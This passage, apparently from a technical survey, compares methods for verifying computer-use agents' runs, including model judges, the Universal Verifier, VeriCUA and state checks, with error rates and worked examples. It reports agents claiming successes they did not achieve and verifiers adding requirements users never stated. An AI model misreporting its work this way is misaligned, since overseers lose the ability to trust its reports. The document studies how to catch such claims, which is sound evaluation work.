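| macOSWorld | 91% | 89% | 0.76 | 0.058 |
| Windows Agent Arena | 71% | 75% | 0.66 | 0.091 |
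| OSWorld (Linux) | 77% | 79% | 0.71 | 0.074 |

These accuracies are hard to interpret because the study doesn't give the share of runs that succeeded. If most runs had failed, a judge that rejected everything would score well. GPT-4o's accuracy also varied widely on macOS, from 91% on macOSWorld to between 61% and 69% in the earlier test, which had different tasks, agents and labels.

The Brier score measures calibration, or how well a judge's stated confidence matches the results. If pᵢ is the stated probability that run i succeeded, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then over N runs

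Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A judge that is 90% confident that a failed run succeeded adds 0.81 to the sum. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always answers 50% scores 0.25. GPT-4o's score of 0.091 on Windows is surprisingly good for a judge that was wrong on 29% of the runs. If the cut-off for a pass is 50%, every wrong verdict adds at least 0.25 to the sum, so the errors account for at least 0.29 × 0.25, or about 0.073, of the score. Nearly all the wrong verdicts must have had a confidence close to 50%, and nearly all the right ones must have been close to certain. Developers should check whether this pattern holds on their own runs before using a judge's confidence to decide which verdicts need human review.

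Sumyk and Kosovan suggest treating disagreement between judges as a sign that the last frame doesn't show whether the task was done. Agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is right, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, a majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. For 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict, but a majority vote doesn't show which one.

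### Every frame at once, or a selection

A judge could instead receive every frame. It would then have all the recorded visual evidence, but the few decisive images would be mixed in with dozens of irrelevant ones, and a long run might exceed the model's input limit. Two widely used judges of web agents handle this problem in different ways. One comes from WebVoyager, a 2024 web agent and benchmark, and the other is WebJudge, which *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced.

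| | WebVoyager's judge | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model in the comparisons below | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
| Frames | All of them, or the last 30 of a longer run | Those that score highest for relevance |
| List of actions | No | Yes, in full |
| Agent's final answer | Yes | No |

WebJudge extracts the key points of the task from the instruction. It then scores each frame from 1 to 5 for relevance, discards those below a threshold, and judges the run from the remaining frames and the actions. Suppose a user wants the cheapest hotel with free parking, and the agent sets the parking filter at step 5 of a 50-step run. WebVoyager's judge would receive only the last 30 frames, which might not show the filter. WebJudge could keep the frame from step 5, and the click would also be in its list of actions. However, WebJudge doesn't receive the agent's final answer, so it might pass a run in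 which the agent found the right hotel but gave the user the wrong name.

Rosset and colleagues cite a comparison in which WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs and WebVoyager's judge on 78.7%. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports 97.0% for a judge that also reads the requests a web page sends while it runs, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge. The new judge used a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the extra data may not explain the whole difference.

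A judge's overall agreement with human labels doesn't show which kind of error it makes. *StructAgent* (2026) tested a judge modelled on WebJudge on 150 human-labelled runs. The judge agreed with the labels on 129, wrongly passed 7 and wrongly rejected 14. Published error figures need careful reading, because the paper's results table lists 4.7% false positives and 9.3% false negatives as shares of all 150 runs. A false positive rate is normally the share of failed runs that were wrongly passed, so if 50 of the runs had failed, it would be 7 in 50, or 14%.

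*AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared several judge designs on 1,302 runs that experts had labelled. One judge worked from a written caption of the final screenshot, another from summaries of how the page changed at each step, and a third from the final screenshot or accessibility tree. None had a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had actually failed.

### The agent's account of its own run

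A judge that receives the text of the agent's actions and reasoning may rely on it more than on the pictures. Sun and colleagues tested this on OSReward, a set of 1,019 human-labelled runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Varying the number of final frames between 1 and 16 changed accuracy by two or three points, in no consistent direction. Removing the text lowered accuracy by an average of 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. By comparison, repeating a judgment on identical input, with some randomness in the model's output, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts.

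The action history is valuable because it records what the agent typed on pages that the last frames no longer show. But an agent can also report a success that it didn't achieve. About two thirds of the judges' errors were cases where they accepted an unfinished task. In one run, the agent entered a plausible formula in Calc and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the source figures were visibly nonzero. The judges' instructions already included a warning that the action history might wrongly claim success, so a warning alone isn't enough.

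Sun and colleagues also put together a harder subset of 284 runs, mostly ones that human annotators had disagreed on. About 70% of these runs were failures, many of which looked like successes.

| Judge | False positive rate, all runs | False negative rate, all runs | False positive rate, hard runs | False negative rate, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% | 30% | 30% |
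| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 27% | 23% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 3% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54% | under 1% | 99% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge overall, at 89.7%. On the hard runs, it accepted most of the real successes, but its accuracy was 69.7%, no better than that of a judge that rejected everything. Qwen3-VL-30B passed nearly every hard run, so a developer who trained an agent on its verdicts would mostly be rewarding failed runs that looked successful. More reasoning helped the strongest models only a little. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.4% between its medium and highest tested settings.

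The judges' false positive rate was also higher on longer runs. On OSWorld, it was 20% for shorter runs and 37% for runs of more than 16 steps. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the last five frames can't confirm everything in a long task. Adding a few more final frames may not help if the evidence is near the beginning of the run.

### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, designed their Universal Verifier to find evidence anywhere in a run and check the agent's claims against it. They published it in April 2026.

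The verifier starts by writing a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, from the instruction alone. In early versions, a model wrote the rubric and scored the run against it in one reply, and it tended to choose criteria that matched what the agent had done. It also often added requirements that the user hadn't stated. One task was to find a live music event and some songs by its performers. The old rubric deducted points for missing ticket prices and web links, which nobody had requested, and the run scored 5 out of 9. With an improved rubric, it scored 5 out of 6. Better rubrics accounted for about half of the verifier's total improvement in agreement with people.

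The criteria also have to be independent, so that one mistake isn't penalized twice. When an agent had to find the net worth of the band member with the longest surname, it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for choosing the wrong member but not for the lookup, because it found Timberlake's net worth correctly.

Next, the verifier scores the rubric from the agent's text without any pictures. A model then rates every frame for its relevance to every criterion. For a successful run of the spreadsheet task, the ratings might look like this, on a scale from 0 to 10:

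| Frame | B7 contains 1,450 | The file is saved |
|---|---|---|
| s0: 1,200 in B7 | 3 | 0 |
| s1: B7 selected | 3 | 0 |
| s2: the new figure, still in editing mode | 6 | 0 |
| s3: 1,450 in B7 | 9 | 1 |
| s4: the question about the file format | 7 | 9 |
| s5: the spreadsheet, with no dialog | 9 | 8 |

If the verifier keeps two frames per criterion, it uses s3 and s5 to check the figure, and s4 and s5 to check the save. A judge with only the last frame would miss the evidence in s4 that a save was in progress. When frames tie, the verifier keeps the later one, which is more likely to show the current state.

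A model describes what each selected frame shows about its criterion. The verifier then scores the whole rubric again, relying on the frames wherever they conflict with the agent's text. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning method had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract on the screen gave 2.8%. The earlier scoring without frames helps expose such errors, because a model that already has the frames may fill in evidence for claims the agent made without any.

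A separate pass then checks for side effects the user didn't request. In one example, the user wanted to compare two shops' delivery options for a car part, and the agent put the part in a shopping cart.

The verifier finishes with two verdicts. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned, counting only the criteria that apply:

r_proc = points earned / points available

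One user asked for the price of a window seat on a direct flight. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for searching correctly, 7 of 7 for establishing that there were direct flights, and 1 of 4 for reporting the price. Its score was therefore 10/13, or about 0.77, which is below the minimum of 0.8 that Rosset and colleagues set for a good process. If there had been no direct flight, the price criterion would not have applied and the score would have been 9/9.

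The outcome verdict is a yes or no on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login page, and reports this, gets a full process score and a failed outcome. The separate scores let a developer tell a weak agent from a blocked one. A side effect can make the outcome a failure, but it lowers the process score only in proportion to its seriousness.

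All this takes many calls to a model, about 65 for a typical run with 47 frames and three criteria.

### Error rates on CUAVerifierBench

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues assembled CUAVerifierBench, which contains two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. Annotators on the team labelled one set of 140 runs. For the other set, of 106 runs, the company Browserbase managed outside annotators, at least two for each run. The results for the outcome verdict are:

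| Judge | Model | False positive rate, 140 runs | False negative rate, 140 runs | False positive rate, 106 runs | False negative rate, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager's | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

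The Universal Verifier passes very few failed runs, but it rejects nearly a third of the successful ones. Its kappa with the human labels is 0.64 on the 140 runs and 0.58 on the 106.

Giving the older judges a stronger model made them stricter. On the 140 runs, WebVoyager's judge passed far fewer failed runs when it used GPT-5.2, but it rejected nearly twice as many successful ones. Its kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.43, while WebJudge's fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier's advantage comes from its design rather than its model.

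Their further tests support only part of this conclusion. With GPT-4o on the same 140 runs, the Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.53, well above the 0.31 of WebVoyager's judge with that model, so the design does improve agreement. But its false positive rate was 0.36, not much below the 0.45 of WebVoyager's judge, so the near-zero false positive rate also depends on the model. GPT-5.2 was also one of the strictest judges in the tests by Sun and colleagues, which used a much simpler design.

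The 0.01 false positive rate is probably optimistic for two other reasons. The first author developed the verifier over 32 experiments and measured its agreement with people on these same 140 runs, so its rules may fit those runs unusually well. The published rates also imply that only 59 of the runs were failures, and a judge that passes none of 59 failures could still pass up to about 5% of failures in the long run.

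The labels for the 106 runs have a different weakness, which is that the annotators could revise them after seeing the verifier's verdict. They first judged each run without the verdict, then saw it with its reasons and stated whether they agreed. About one in six of their outcome judgments (34) changed, and 31 of these went from success to failure in line with the verifier. The rates in the table use the revised labels. Against the original labels, the verifier's false negative rate was 0.62 and its kappa only 0.39.

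Many of the changes were probably corrections. One task was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator had passed the run because the agent set the right filters, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car that was still visible in the results. However, people may also accept a confident but wrong explanation, and the study can't separate the two effects. Researchers could separate them by showing some annotators a plausible argument for the opposite verdict and counting how many change their minds.

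Rosset and colleagues say that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, which is true for the revised labels but not the original ones. On the revised labels, the verifier's kappa with people is 0.58, slightly above the 0.53 between annotators. On the original labels, it is 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators.

### How many of the passes are genuine

A developer who uses a judge to select training examples, or to report an agent's success rate, needs to know what share of the passes are genuine. This depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the judge. If p is the agent's true success rate, FPR the judge's false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate, then

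share genuine = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 runs. With the rates from CUAVerifierBench, the expected results are:

| Judge, with its original model | Rates from | Successes passed | Failures passed | Share of passes that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's | 140 runs | 15.2 | 36.0 | 30% |
| WebJudge | 140 runs | 13.4 | 17.6 | 43% |
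| Universal Verifier | 140 runs | 13.6 | 0.8 | 94% |
| Universal Verifier | 106 runs | 13.8 | 6.4 | 68% |

The Universal Verifier's two rows differ mainly because its false positive rate is 0.01 in one and 0.08 in the other. When failures outnumber successes four to one, raising the false positive rate by a few points reduces the share of passes that are genuine far more than raising the false negative rate by the same amount. If the false positive rate were actually 5%, which the 140 runs can't rule out, about 77% of the passes would be genuine.

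An agent's apparent score also depends on the judge, so scores from different judges are not comparable, even on identical tasks. This agent's true success rate is 20%, but WebVoyager's judge would report 51% and the Universal Verifier 14%. Real benchmarks show similar gaps. On WebVoyager's tasks, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% according to the benchmark's judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. For an agent built on GPT-5, the figures were 90.6% and 71.0%. Since one judge is lenient and the other strict, the true rates are probably in between.

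A judge that is bad at catching failures can still be right about most of the runs it passes, if few runs failed. *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to filter computer-generated training runs, and people who reviewed 100 of the runs that passed agreed with the model on 87. But the system wrote each task description after the run, based on what the agent had done, so there were probably few mismatches to catch. The review also left out rejected runs, so it doesn't measure how many good ones the filter discarded.

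### Judges trained on recorded runs

The judges described so far are general models given written instructions. Some researchers instead train a model specifically to judge runs, which can also make judging much cheaper. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, OS-Shepherd-9B, on about 97,000 judgments that several strong models agreed on. They then briefly trained it with reinforcement learning on mistakes, mainly failures that looked like successes.

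Training cut the model's false positive rate on OSReward from 40% to 14% but raised its false negative rate from 1% to 13%. The trained model still judged 42% of the hard failures to be successes, down from 86%. Judging all of OSReward cost $1.36 with this model and about $45 with GPT-5.5, which was about three points more accurate overall and seven points more accurate on the hard runs.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained a judge called ExeVRM that receives only the instruction and a video. It doesn't receive the agent's text, so a false claim of success there can't influence it. The video consists of one frame from after each action, played at one frame a second, so it misses anything that appeared on screen only between those frames.

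Most of each frame repeats the one before, so ExeVRM removes the repetition before judging. It divides every frame into small patches and drops any patch that is nearly identical to the last one it kept from the same position. It also removes large uniform areas such as blank backgrounds. In the spreadsheet task, ExeVRM would keep the new patch containing B7 when the figure changed, but would keep only one copy of the unchanged toolbar.

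On 789 test videos, about half of them successes, the larger version of ExeVRM was 84.7% accurate and accepted 87.7% of the successes. The best general model, Seed-2.0 Pro, was 80.3% accurate and accepted 74.7% of the successes.

ExeVRM's lead doesn't extend to real failures by agents. For most of the test, the researchers took recordings of successful work and made negative examples by pairing a recording with an instruction it didn't fulfil. These examples test whether a model can detect that a recording belongs to a different task, which is useful but differs from noticing that an agent missed the last step. Only about a quarter of the test videos showed agents' own attempts at OSWorld tasks. On those, ExeVRM was 82.5% accurate, the same as GPT-5.2 and below Seed-2.0 Pro's 85.1%.

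Song and colleagues also argue that a judge needs the whole sequence of frames. Judges that used one or two screenshots and a list of actions scored between 55% and 78% on two parts of the test, where ExeVRM scored 84% and 89%. Untrained judges that received every frame did even worse, at 46% to 64%, but their frames were shrunk to 360 lines to fit in memory. Low resolution can't be the main reason, because a version of ExeVRM trained at 360 lines still reached 81.5% on the full test. Training probably explains most of the difference. It may also help explain why Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found little benefit from extra frames. Their judges had no special training in using the frames, and could also learn about earlier steps from the agent's text.

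ExeVRM can also mark the time range in which a run first went wrong. Song and colleagues scored each model's range by dividing its overlap with the annotators' range by the total time the two ranges cover. If the model marks seconds 10 to 20 and the annotators mark 15 to 25, the score is 5/15, or about 0.33. ExeVRM scored higher than the other models, and its marks could help a reviewer go straight to the relevant part of a long video.

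### Errors in the human labels

All these error rates are accurate only if the reference labels are right, but people often disagree about whether a run succeeded. For OSReward, three annotators reviewed each of 1,128 runs, looking at every frame and action, and were unanimous on only 75%. Senior reviewers settled the rest together, and the team discarded 109 runs. A later review of 373 difficult runs found 18 wrong labels. The labelling took about 800 hours.

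Some disagreements come from missed details and others from different standards. If a user asks for a table through Resy and the agent books it through OpenTable, Rosset and colleagues would normally accept the result. Under the OSReward rules, an answer that the agent gave from memory counts as a failure even if it is correct, because the agent didn't check it on the computer, though a user who only wanted the answer might be satisfied. A judge can therefore appear inaccurate because it applies a different but reasonable rule, and stating the rule in its instructions should remove some of these disagreements.

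Even a few labeling mistakes can make a good judge look poor. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs succeed, and annotators mislabel 5% of the successes and 5% of the failures. They would label 23 runs as successes, 4 of which actually failed. A perfect judge would reject those 4, so its measured false negative rate would be 4 in 23, or 17%. Its measured false positive rate would be only 1 in 77, or about 1%. Such mistakes may explain part of the Universal Verifier's high false negative rate, especially when it is measured against the annotators' original labels. They can't explain all of it unless the annotators overlooked many failures. A later section covers how well people notice errors when they review a run.

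Reviewing a recording more closely can correct a label only if the recording contains the necessary evidence. If it doesn't show whether the agent saved a file, three careful annotators may agree that it did and still be wrong. The verifier in *VeriCUA*, described in the next section, can look for evidence outside the recording.

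## Checking what the screen does not show

Even a complete and unaltered recording may not show whether the agent finished the task. Suppose the agent in the spreadsheet task types 1450 into B7, presses Enter and reports that it has updated the file, but never saves it. Every later frame shows 1,450 in B7, while a script that reads the cell from budget.xlsx on the disk returns 1,200. On the screen, only Calc's small icon for unsaved changes distinguishes this run from a successful one.

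Several other kinds of fact can be missing from the frames:

| Open question | What the frames may show | Where to look instead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent save the file? | The edited document | The file on disk |
| What did a background process do? | An idle desktop | The list of running processes, and the files they wrote |
| What lies outside the visible area? | The first rows of a long sheet | The whole document |
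| Did a remote system accept the request? | A message such as "Submitted" | The record in the remote system |

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an OSWorld run in which an agent was asked to turn on Do Not Disturb in Ubuntu. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed and the next frame showed only the desktop. The agent reported success. A second agent, acting as the verifier, couldn't tell from the recorded frames whether the switch was on, so it reopened the panel on the same machine, found the switch still off, and confirmed this with shell commands.

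### How VeriCUA gathers and weighs evidence

The verifier in *VeriCUA*, which researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong published in October 2026, does this sort of inspection in four fixed stages after the agent has stopped.

1. It inspects the context. On a live machine, this means finding out which applications are installed, where they keep their files and how their databases are organised.
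2. It writes a list of requirements from the instruction and this context. Each is either hard, meaning that the run fails without it, or soft.
3. It chooses checks for the requirements that are still open. It can take a new screenshot, enlarge part of an old one, read a file or query a database, and each result influences what it checks next.
4. It marks every requirement met, unmet or unknown. The run succeeds if all the hard requirements are met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise the verifier abstains.

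The verifier can use the context to decide where to look, but must not use it to add conditions to the task. If a user asks the agent to save a note, the folder where the application normally keeps notes is a good place to search. An agent that saved the note somewhere else has still done what the user asked.

The last stage depends on two distinctions between kinds of evidence. Attested evidence is an observation of the task's state, such as a file's contents or a frame from after the action. Asserted evidence records what the agent intended or claimed, such as its final message. A frame from before an action also counts as asserted evidence when the question is what that action achieved. Asserted evidence can help in deciding where to look, but it is never enough to mark a requirement as met.

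The other distinction is between persistent state, such as files, databases and stored settings, and volatile state, such as the current screen or the clipboard. On a live machine, one attested observation of persistent state is enough to mark a requirement as met, while observations of volatile state can only be supporting evidence.

For the unsaved spreadsheet, the requirement "the saved file has 1,450 in B7" might attract this evidence:

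| Evidence | Kind | Effect on the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message that it updated the file | Asserted | None on its own |
| A current screenshot with 1,450 in B7 | Attested, volatile | Supports the visible figure, but not the save |
| The file on disk, with 1,200 in B7 | Attested, persistent | Counts against it |
| The file's modification time, from before the run | Attested, persistent | Counts against it |

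The verifier needs two separate observations to mark a requirement unmet. Here, the file's contents are one and its modification time is the other. With the contents alone, the verifier would have marked the requirement unknown. It makes sense to require more evidence for "unmet" than for "met", because a check can find nothing simply by looking in the wrong place. For the same reason, the verifier treats a file search with no results as weak evidence.

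To check a requirement about what changed, the verifier also needs a record from before the run. In one AndroidWorld task, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. The study's other two judges passed the run, but the verifier rejected it after counting the new files in the phone's media store.

### Results with the machine available

*VeriCUA* compares its verifier with two simpler ones. One is a model judge that receives the instruction and the final screenshot. The other is a generated script, a checking program that a model writes for the task and runs once with full access to the device. All three verifiers used Gemini 3 Flash and were compared against the official checks of three benchmarks. One of these benchmarks, ScienceBoard, consists of tasks in scientific desktop software.

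| | OSWorld | ScienceBoard | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, model judge | 27.9% | 24.8% | 15.4% |
| False positive rate, generated script | 25.9% | 21.7% | 16.9% |
| False positive rate, VeriCUA | 13.9% | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| Share of runs VeriCUA decided | 78% | 70% | 82% |
| VeriCUA's accuracy on those runs | 88.7% | 91.6% | 95.1% |

The AndroidWorld column is the least certain. The other published figures are consistent with 74 runs, 41 of which failed, and imply rates of about 7% for VeriCUA and 20% for the generated script.

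These false positive rates count an abstention as a rejection, which favours a verifier that abstains a lot. For OSWorld, the published percentages imply roughly the following counts:

| | Passed | Rejected | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 114 | 4 | 42 | 160 |
| Run failed | 28 | 136 | 37 | 201 |

VeriCUA passed 28 of the 164 failures it reached a decision on, or 17%. That is still well below the model judge's 27.9%, though the undecided failures were probably harder than average. The verifier hardly ever rejected a success, but it left about a quarter of them undecided.

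Developers can reasonably discard the undecided runs when collecting training examples, but discarding them is misleading when reporting a success rate. The verifier passed 142 of the 282 runs it decided, or 50%, while the official success rate was 44%. Counting all 79 undecided runs as failures gives 39%, and counting them all as successes gives 61%. Reporting that range is more honest than choosing a single figure, and people could review the undecided runs to narrow it.

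The verifier is most useful when an agent wrongly reports that it has finished. Across the three benchmarks, it rejected about 80% of these false claims, more than either of the other two methods, though some of the rejections are probably abstentions. The gap was widest on ScienceBoard, where the generated script rarely rejected a false claim.

Access to stored data mainly helped the verifier reach a decision. On AndroidWorld, adding file and database checks to screen inspection raised the share of runs it decided from 45% to 82%, and the share of successful runs it passed from 58% to 88%. It passed three of the 41 failed runs with or without these checks. Every additional correct decision depended on a file or an application's stored data.

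Cui and colleagues obtained a somewhat different result with their own verifier on OSWorld-Verified. It starts with the evidence that takes the least effort to examine: the final screenshot and a summary of the actions. It then looks at selected earlier frames, and only after that inspects the machine itself, through shell commands, Python or the mouse and keyboard. Its accuracy, measured against the official scripts, was 83.1%, and fell to 78.5% without any access to the machine. Removing only the shell and Python lowered accuracy by about one point, while removing only the mouse and keyboard lowered it by nearly four. A verifier that can operate the screen can open a settings menu or reload a document, so it can often get the same information that a command would return. Both studies found that newly inspecting the machine gives better results than relying on the recording, but they differ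 on which tools matter most.

Better verdicts also improved training. Cui and colleagues trained the small agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 6,000 tasks, using a different verifier for the reward in each run. Its success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with their verifier and to 30.5% with the next best.

The additional checks take more time and computation. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA took about 97 seconds and 39,000 tokens per run, compared with 60 seconds and 16,000 tokens for the generated script. VeriCUA also needs a machine in the state the agent left it in, so a tester who deletes the virtual machine after each run cannot run VeriCUA later.

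### What VeriCUA can decide from a recording alone

The same procedure has less evidence available when only the recording remains. The verifier goes through the frames and the action log up to three times. In each pass, it searches forward for evidence that a requirement is met, then backward for evidence that it isn't. A requirement counts as met only if every completed pass finds recorded evidence for it, so it matters a great deal whether a frame comes before or after an action.

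Before the search begins, a model makes a single judgment from the last five frames and the agent's text. If the search leaves the task unresolved, the verifier falls back on that judgment. *VeriCUA* reports that this happened on 23% of runs from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. The verifier's overall accuracy of 82.7% on WebArena therefore covers both verdicts based on a full search and ordinary model judgments.

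On the hard subset of OSReward, VeriCUA judged 70.4% of runs correctly, while three other judges using the same model scored between 57.4% and 65.7%. A judge that rejected every run would score nearly as well as VeriCUA, so balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, is a fairer measure. VeriCUA's balanced accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 50% for a judge that rejects everything.

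A stronger model can make up for the simpler method. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge that Sun and colleagues tested, used a single call and nearly matched VeriCUA on the hard runs. On the full OSReward set, it beat VeriCUA's 87.2% by 2.5 points. VeriCUA's accuracy on the hard runs rose to 73.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so searching the recording and using a better model seem to help in different ways.

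The gains came from details that a judge that sees only the final frames would miss. In one phone task, the agent named a park and two of the three other judges accepted the answer, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park. In a shopping task, the final screen showed cheap shoes, but the recorded accessibility tree showed that the page was a keyword search instead of the category the user wanted, and it listed prices above the limit.

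The second example is a good reason to record accessibility trees. In a separate comparison on WebArena, the verifier settled 33% of runs from screenshots alone and 75% from screenshots with trees. Its accuracy was 80.0% in both cases because the fallback supplied the remaining verdicts. With trees alone, it settled 85% of runs, but accuracy fell to 76.7%.

### Correct runs that state checks reject

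All of the error rates for the live machine are calculated as if the official scripts were correct. Cui and colleagues tested that assumption on OSWorld-Verified, itself a corrected edition of OSWorld. The scripts passed 55.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on 361 tasks. People reviewed all the passes and found no mistakes. Two annotators then reviewed the failures; one found 37 runs that had actually succeeded, the other found 35, and they agreed on 34.

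Accepting those 34 raises the agent's success rate from about 56% to 65%. Put another way, the scripts rejected about one in seven of the correct runs. The causes were mundane:

- **One accepted method.** A task asked for Chrome's language to be Korean. The agent changed it with shell commands instead of the menus, and the script rejected the result.
- **An incomplete list of answers.** The agent had to identify a photograph of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script accepted "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg", among others, but not this.
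- **An ambiguous instruction.** A task asked for a new column in a table that had columns A and B. The agent put it in D, and the script checked only C.

Errors like these also distort the measured accuracy of verifiers. The verifier that Cui's team built passed about 31% of the runs that the scripts marked as failures, but about 12% of the runs that people labeled as failures. Most of its apparent false positives were correct runs that the scripts had rejected.

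*VeriCUA* contains similar evidence. Of its 28 apparent false positives on OSWorld, about 18 were runs that the official check had wrongly marked as failures. In 81 of 814 recorded runs from three benchmarks, the verifier's decision contradicted the official label. A second model, which saw neither verdict, agreed with the verifier on 51 of these and with the label on 20, and couldn't decide on 10. A model's opinion is weaker evidence than a human audit, but both suggest that the official checks mislabel some runs. The best agents now score above 85% on OSWorld-Verified, so script errors could explain a fair share of the remaining failures, unless the benchmark's maintainers have since fixed the scripts.

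Reviewers who correct labels by hand need rules, or they may accept an account just because it is plausible. For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers ranked environment state first as evidence, followed by screenshots from before and after the action, the results of the actions, the final answer, and the agent's own notes and analysis. The notes could never override what the reviewers observed. Reviewers changed a failure to a success only when they could document an error in the official check, such as an overly strict text match. Because they reviewed only failures, their corrections could raise but not lower an agent's score.

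Model-written scripts may also query the wrong place. *VeriCUA* gives this as a reason for the poor results of generated scripts on ScienceBoard, where the model had to guess how unfamiliar scientific software stores its data. A script that looks for a saved result in the wrong folder will reject every correct run. One that finds an old file with the expected name may pass a run in which the agent did nothing. Testing a script on a known success and a known failure before using it would expose many of these mistakes.

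### State checks that read too early

A state check can give the wrong answer, even when it looks in the right place, if it runs before the state has finished changing. Suppose the user wants the corrected budget uploaded to a company server. The server acknowledges the request, the agent stops, and a script immediately looks for the file. If the server is still processing the upload, the script reports a failure, although the same check would pass a minute later.

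Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, reproduced this in a small test system. They replayed a fixed set of actions that asked a service to write a value, and delayed the write by 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. A check at the end of the run always agreed with a later check when there was no delay, but disagreed in all 150 trials with a delay. The immediate check counted 50 successes in 200 runs, while checking after the writes had finished gave 200. They added the delays deliberately, so the result shows how the error can occur but not how often it occurs in real benchmarks.

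They recommend giving a final verdict only when no unfinished operation could still change it. The tester can wait until the service reports that the operation has finished, or cancel it and confirm that it can no longer take effect. If neither is possible, the outcome is unresolved. A fixed pause before the check is only a partial solution, because the tester can't be sure it was long enough.

A late write can also spoil the next run. In the same test system, when two runs shared the remote service, the first run's delayed write changed the second run's result in 150 of 200 pairs. Restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot doesn't prevent this, because the service is outside the machine. Giving each run its own account would prevent it, as would resetting the service after the pending writes finish.

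### Keeping the evaluator's actions apart from the agent's

A verifier that operates the machine may change the thing it is checking. If it inspects the unsaved spreadsheet in Calc and closes the window, Calc shows a save prompt, and mistakenly clicking Save writes 1,450 to the file. In the Do Not Disturb example, a stray click on the switch would have completed the agent's task for it. OpenComputer automatically saves before running its checks, which has the same effect by design.

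The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of computer-use models and the system that trains them, states a rule that the agent gets credit only for the state that existed before the evaluator intervened. The system records that state when the agent stops and logs the evaluator's actions separately from the agent's, so later reviewers can tell which of the two opened a window or changed a file. The separation also keeps the evaluator's inspection steps out of the agent's training examples.

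The evaluator uses read-only checks when possible. It can run shell commands from an approved list, but it needs explicit permission for mouse and keyboard actions that might change something. If a necessary check could alter the result, the evaluator runs it on a prepared copy. If the system can't preserve the original state, the evaluator relies on existing records or leaves the question unresolved. When a check fails to run, for example because an inspection tool crashed, the evaluator doesn't count that as the agent failing the task.

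In one example, the agent has to export a workbook as a PDF. The action log shows that the agent issued the export command, and a file check shows that a PDF exists. The evaluator can then open the PDF and compare its contents with the workbook. The file check might be enough if the user wanted only a file, but this task also specified what the PDF should highlight.

Other systems protect the evidence differently. VeriCUA can make only a fixed set of read requests, and it compares a digest of the relevant files before and after each check. On Android, it also works from a saved snapshot, so a tester can repeat the verification from an identical state. Cui and colleagues mainly instructed their verifier not to change anything, which is weaker protection than a tool that can't write, and had a second model screen its actions. They found that the verifier rarely altered important evidence even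 without this restriction, but they still recommend an isolated machine with limited permissions.

### Final states that hide how the agent reached them

A judge can read the final state correctly and still not know how the agent produced it. A spreadsheet with the right total looks the same whether the agent looked up the figures or guessed. For some tasks, the user needs to know which it did before relying on the result.

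Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, designed a verifier called SAURON that compares the final state with the record of the run. In their example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report, and the agent replies only that it has done so. The saved report gives the total spent at Amazon as $1,147, but the account data the agent retrieved during the run gives $1,832.48. A verifier has to compare the report with the log to find this error, because the report exists and includes an Amazon total, and the log shows that the agent consulted the right account.

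SAURON separates finding evidence from accepting it. One model, the investigator, searches the files and the log and proposes specific claims, each with a pointer to its source. The system then fetches the source again. It compares exact values mechanically and gives claims that need interpretation to another model, which receives only the claim and the cited passage so that the investigator's reasoning can't influence it. The verdict on each criterion must rest on claims that passed this check, which the system stores as a receipt.

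The main test used 100 runs of a personal-assistant agent, with 2,586 criteria that people had labelled. The measure was F1, here for detecting unmet criteria:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

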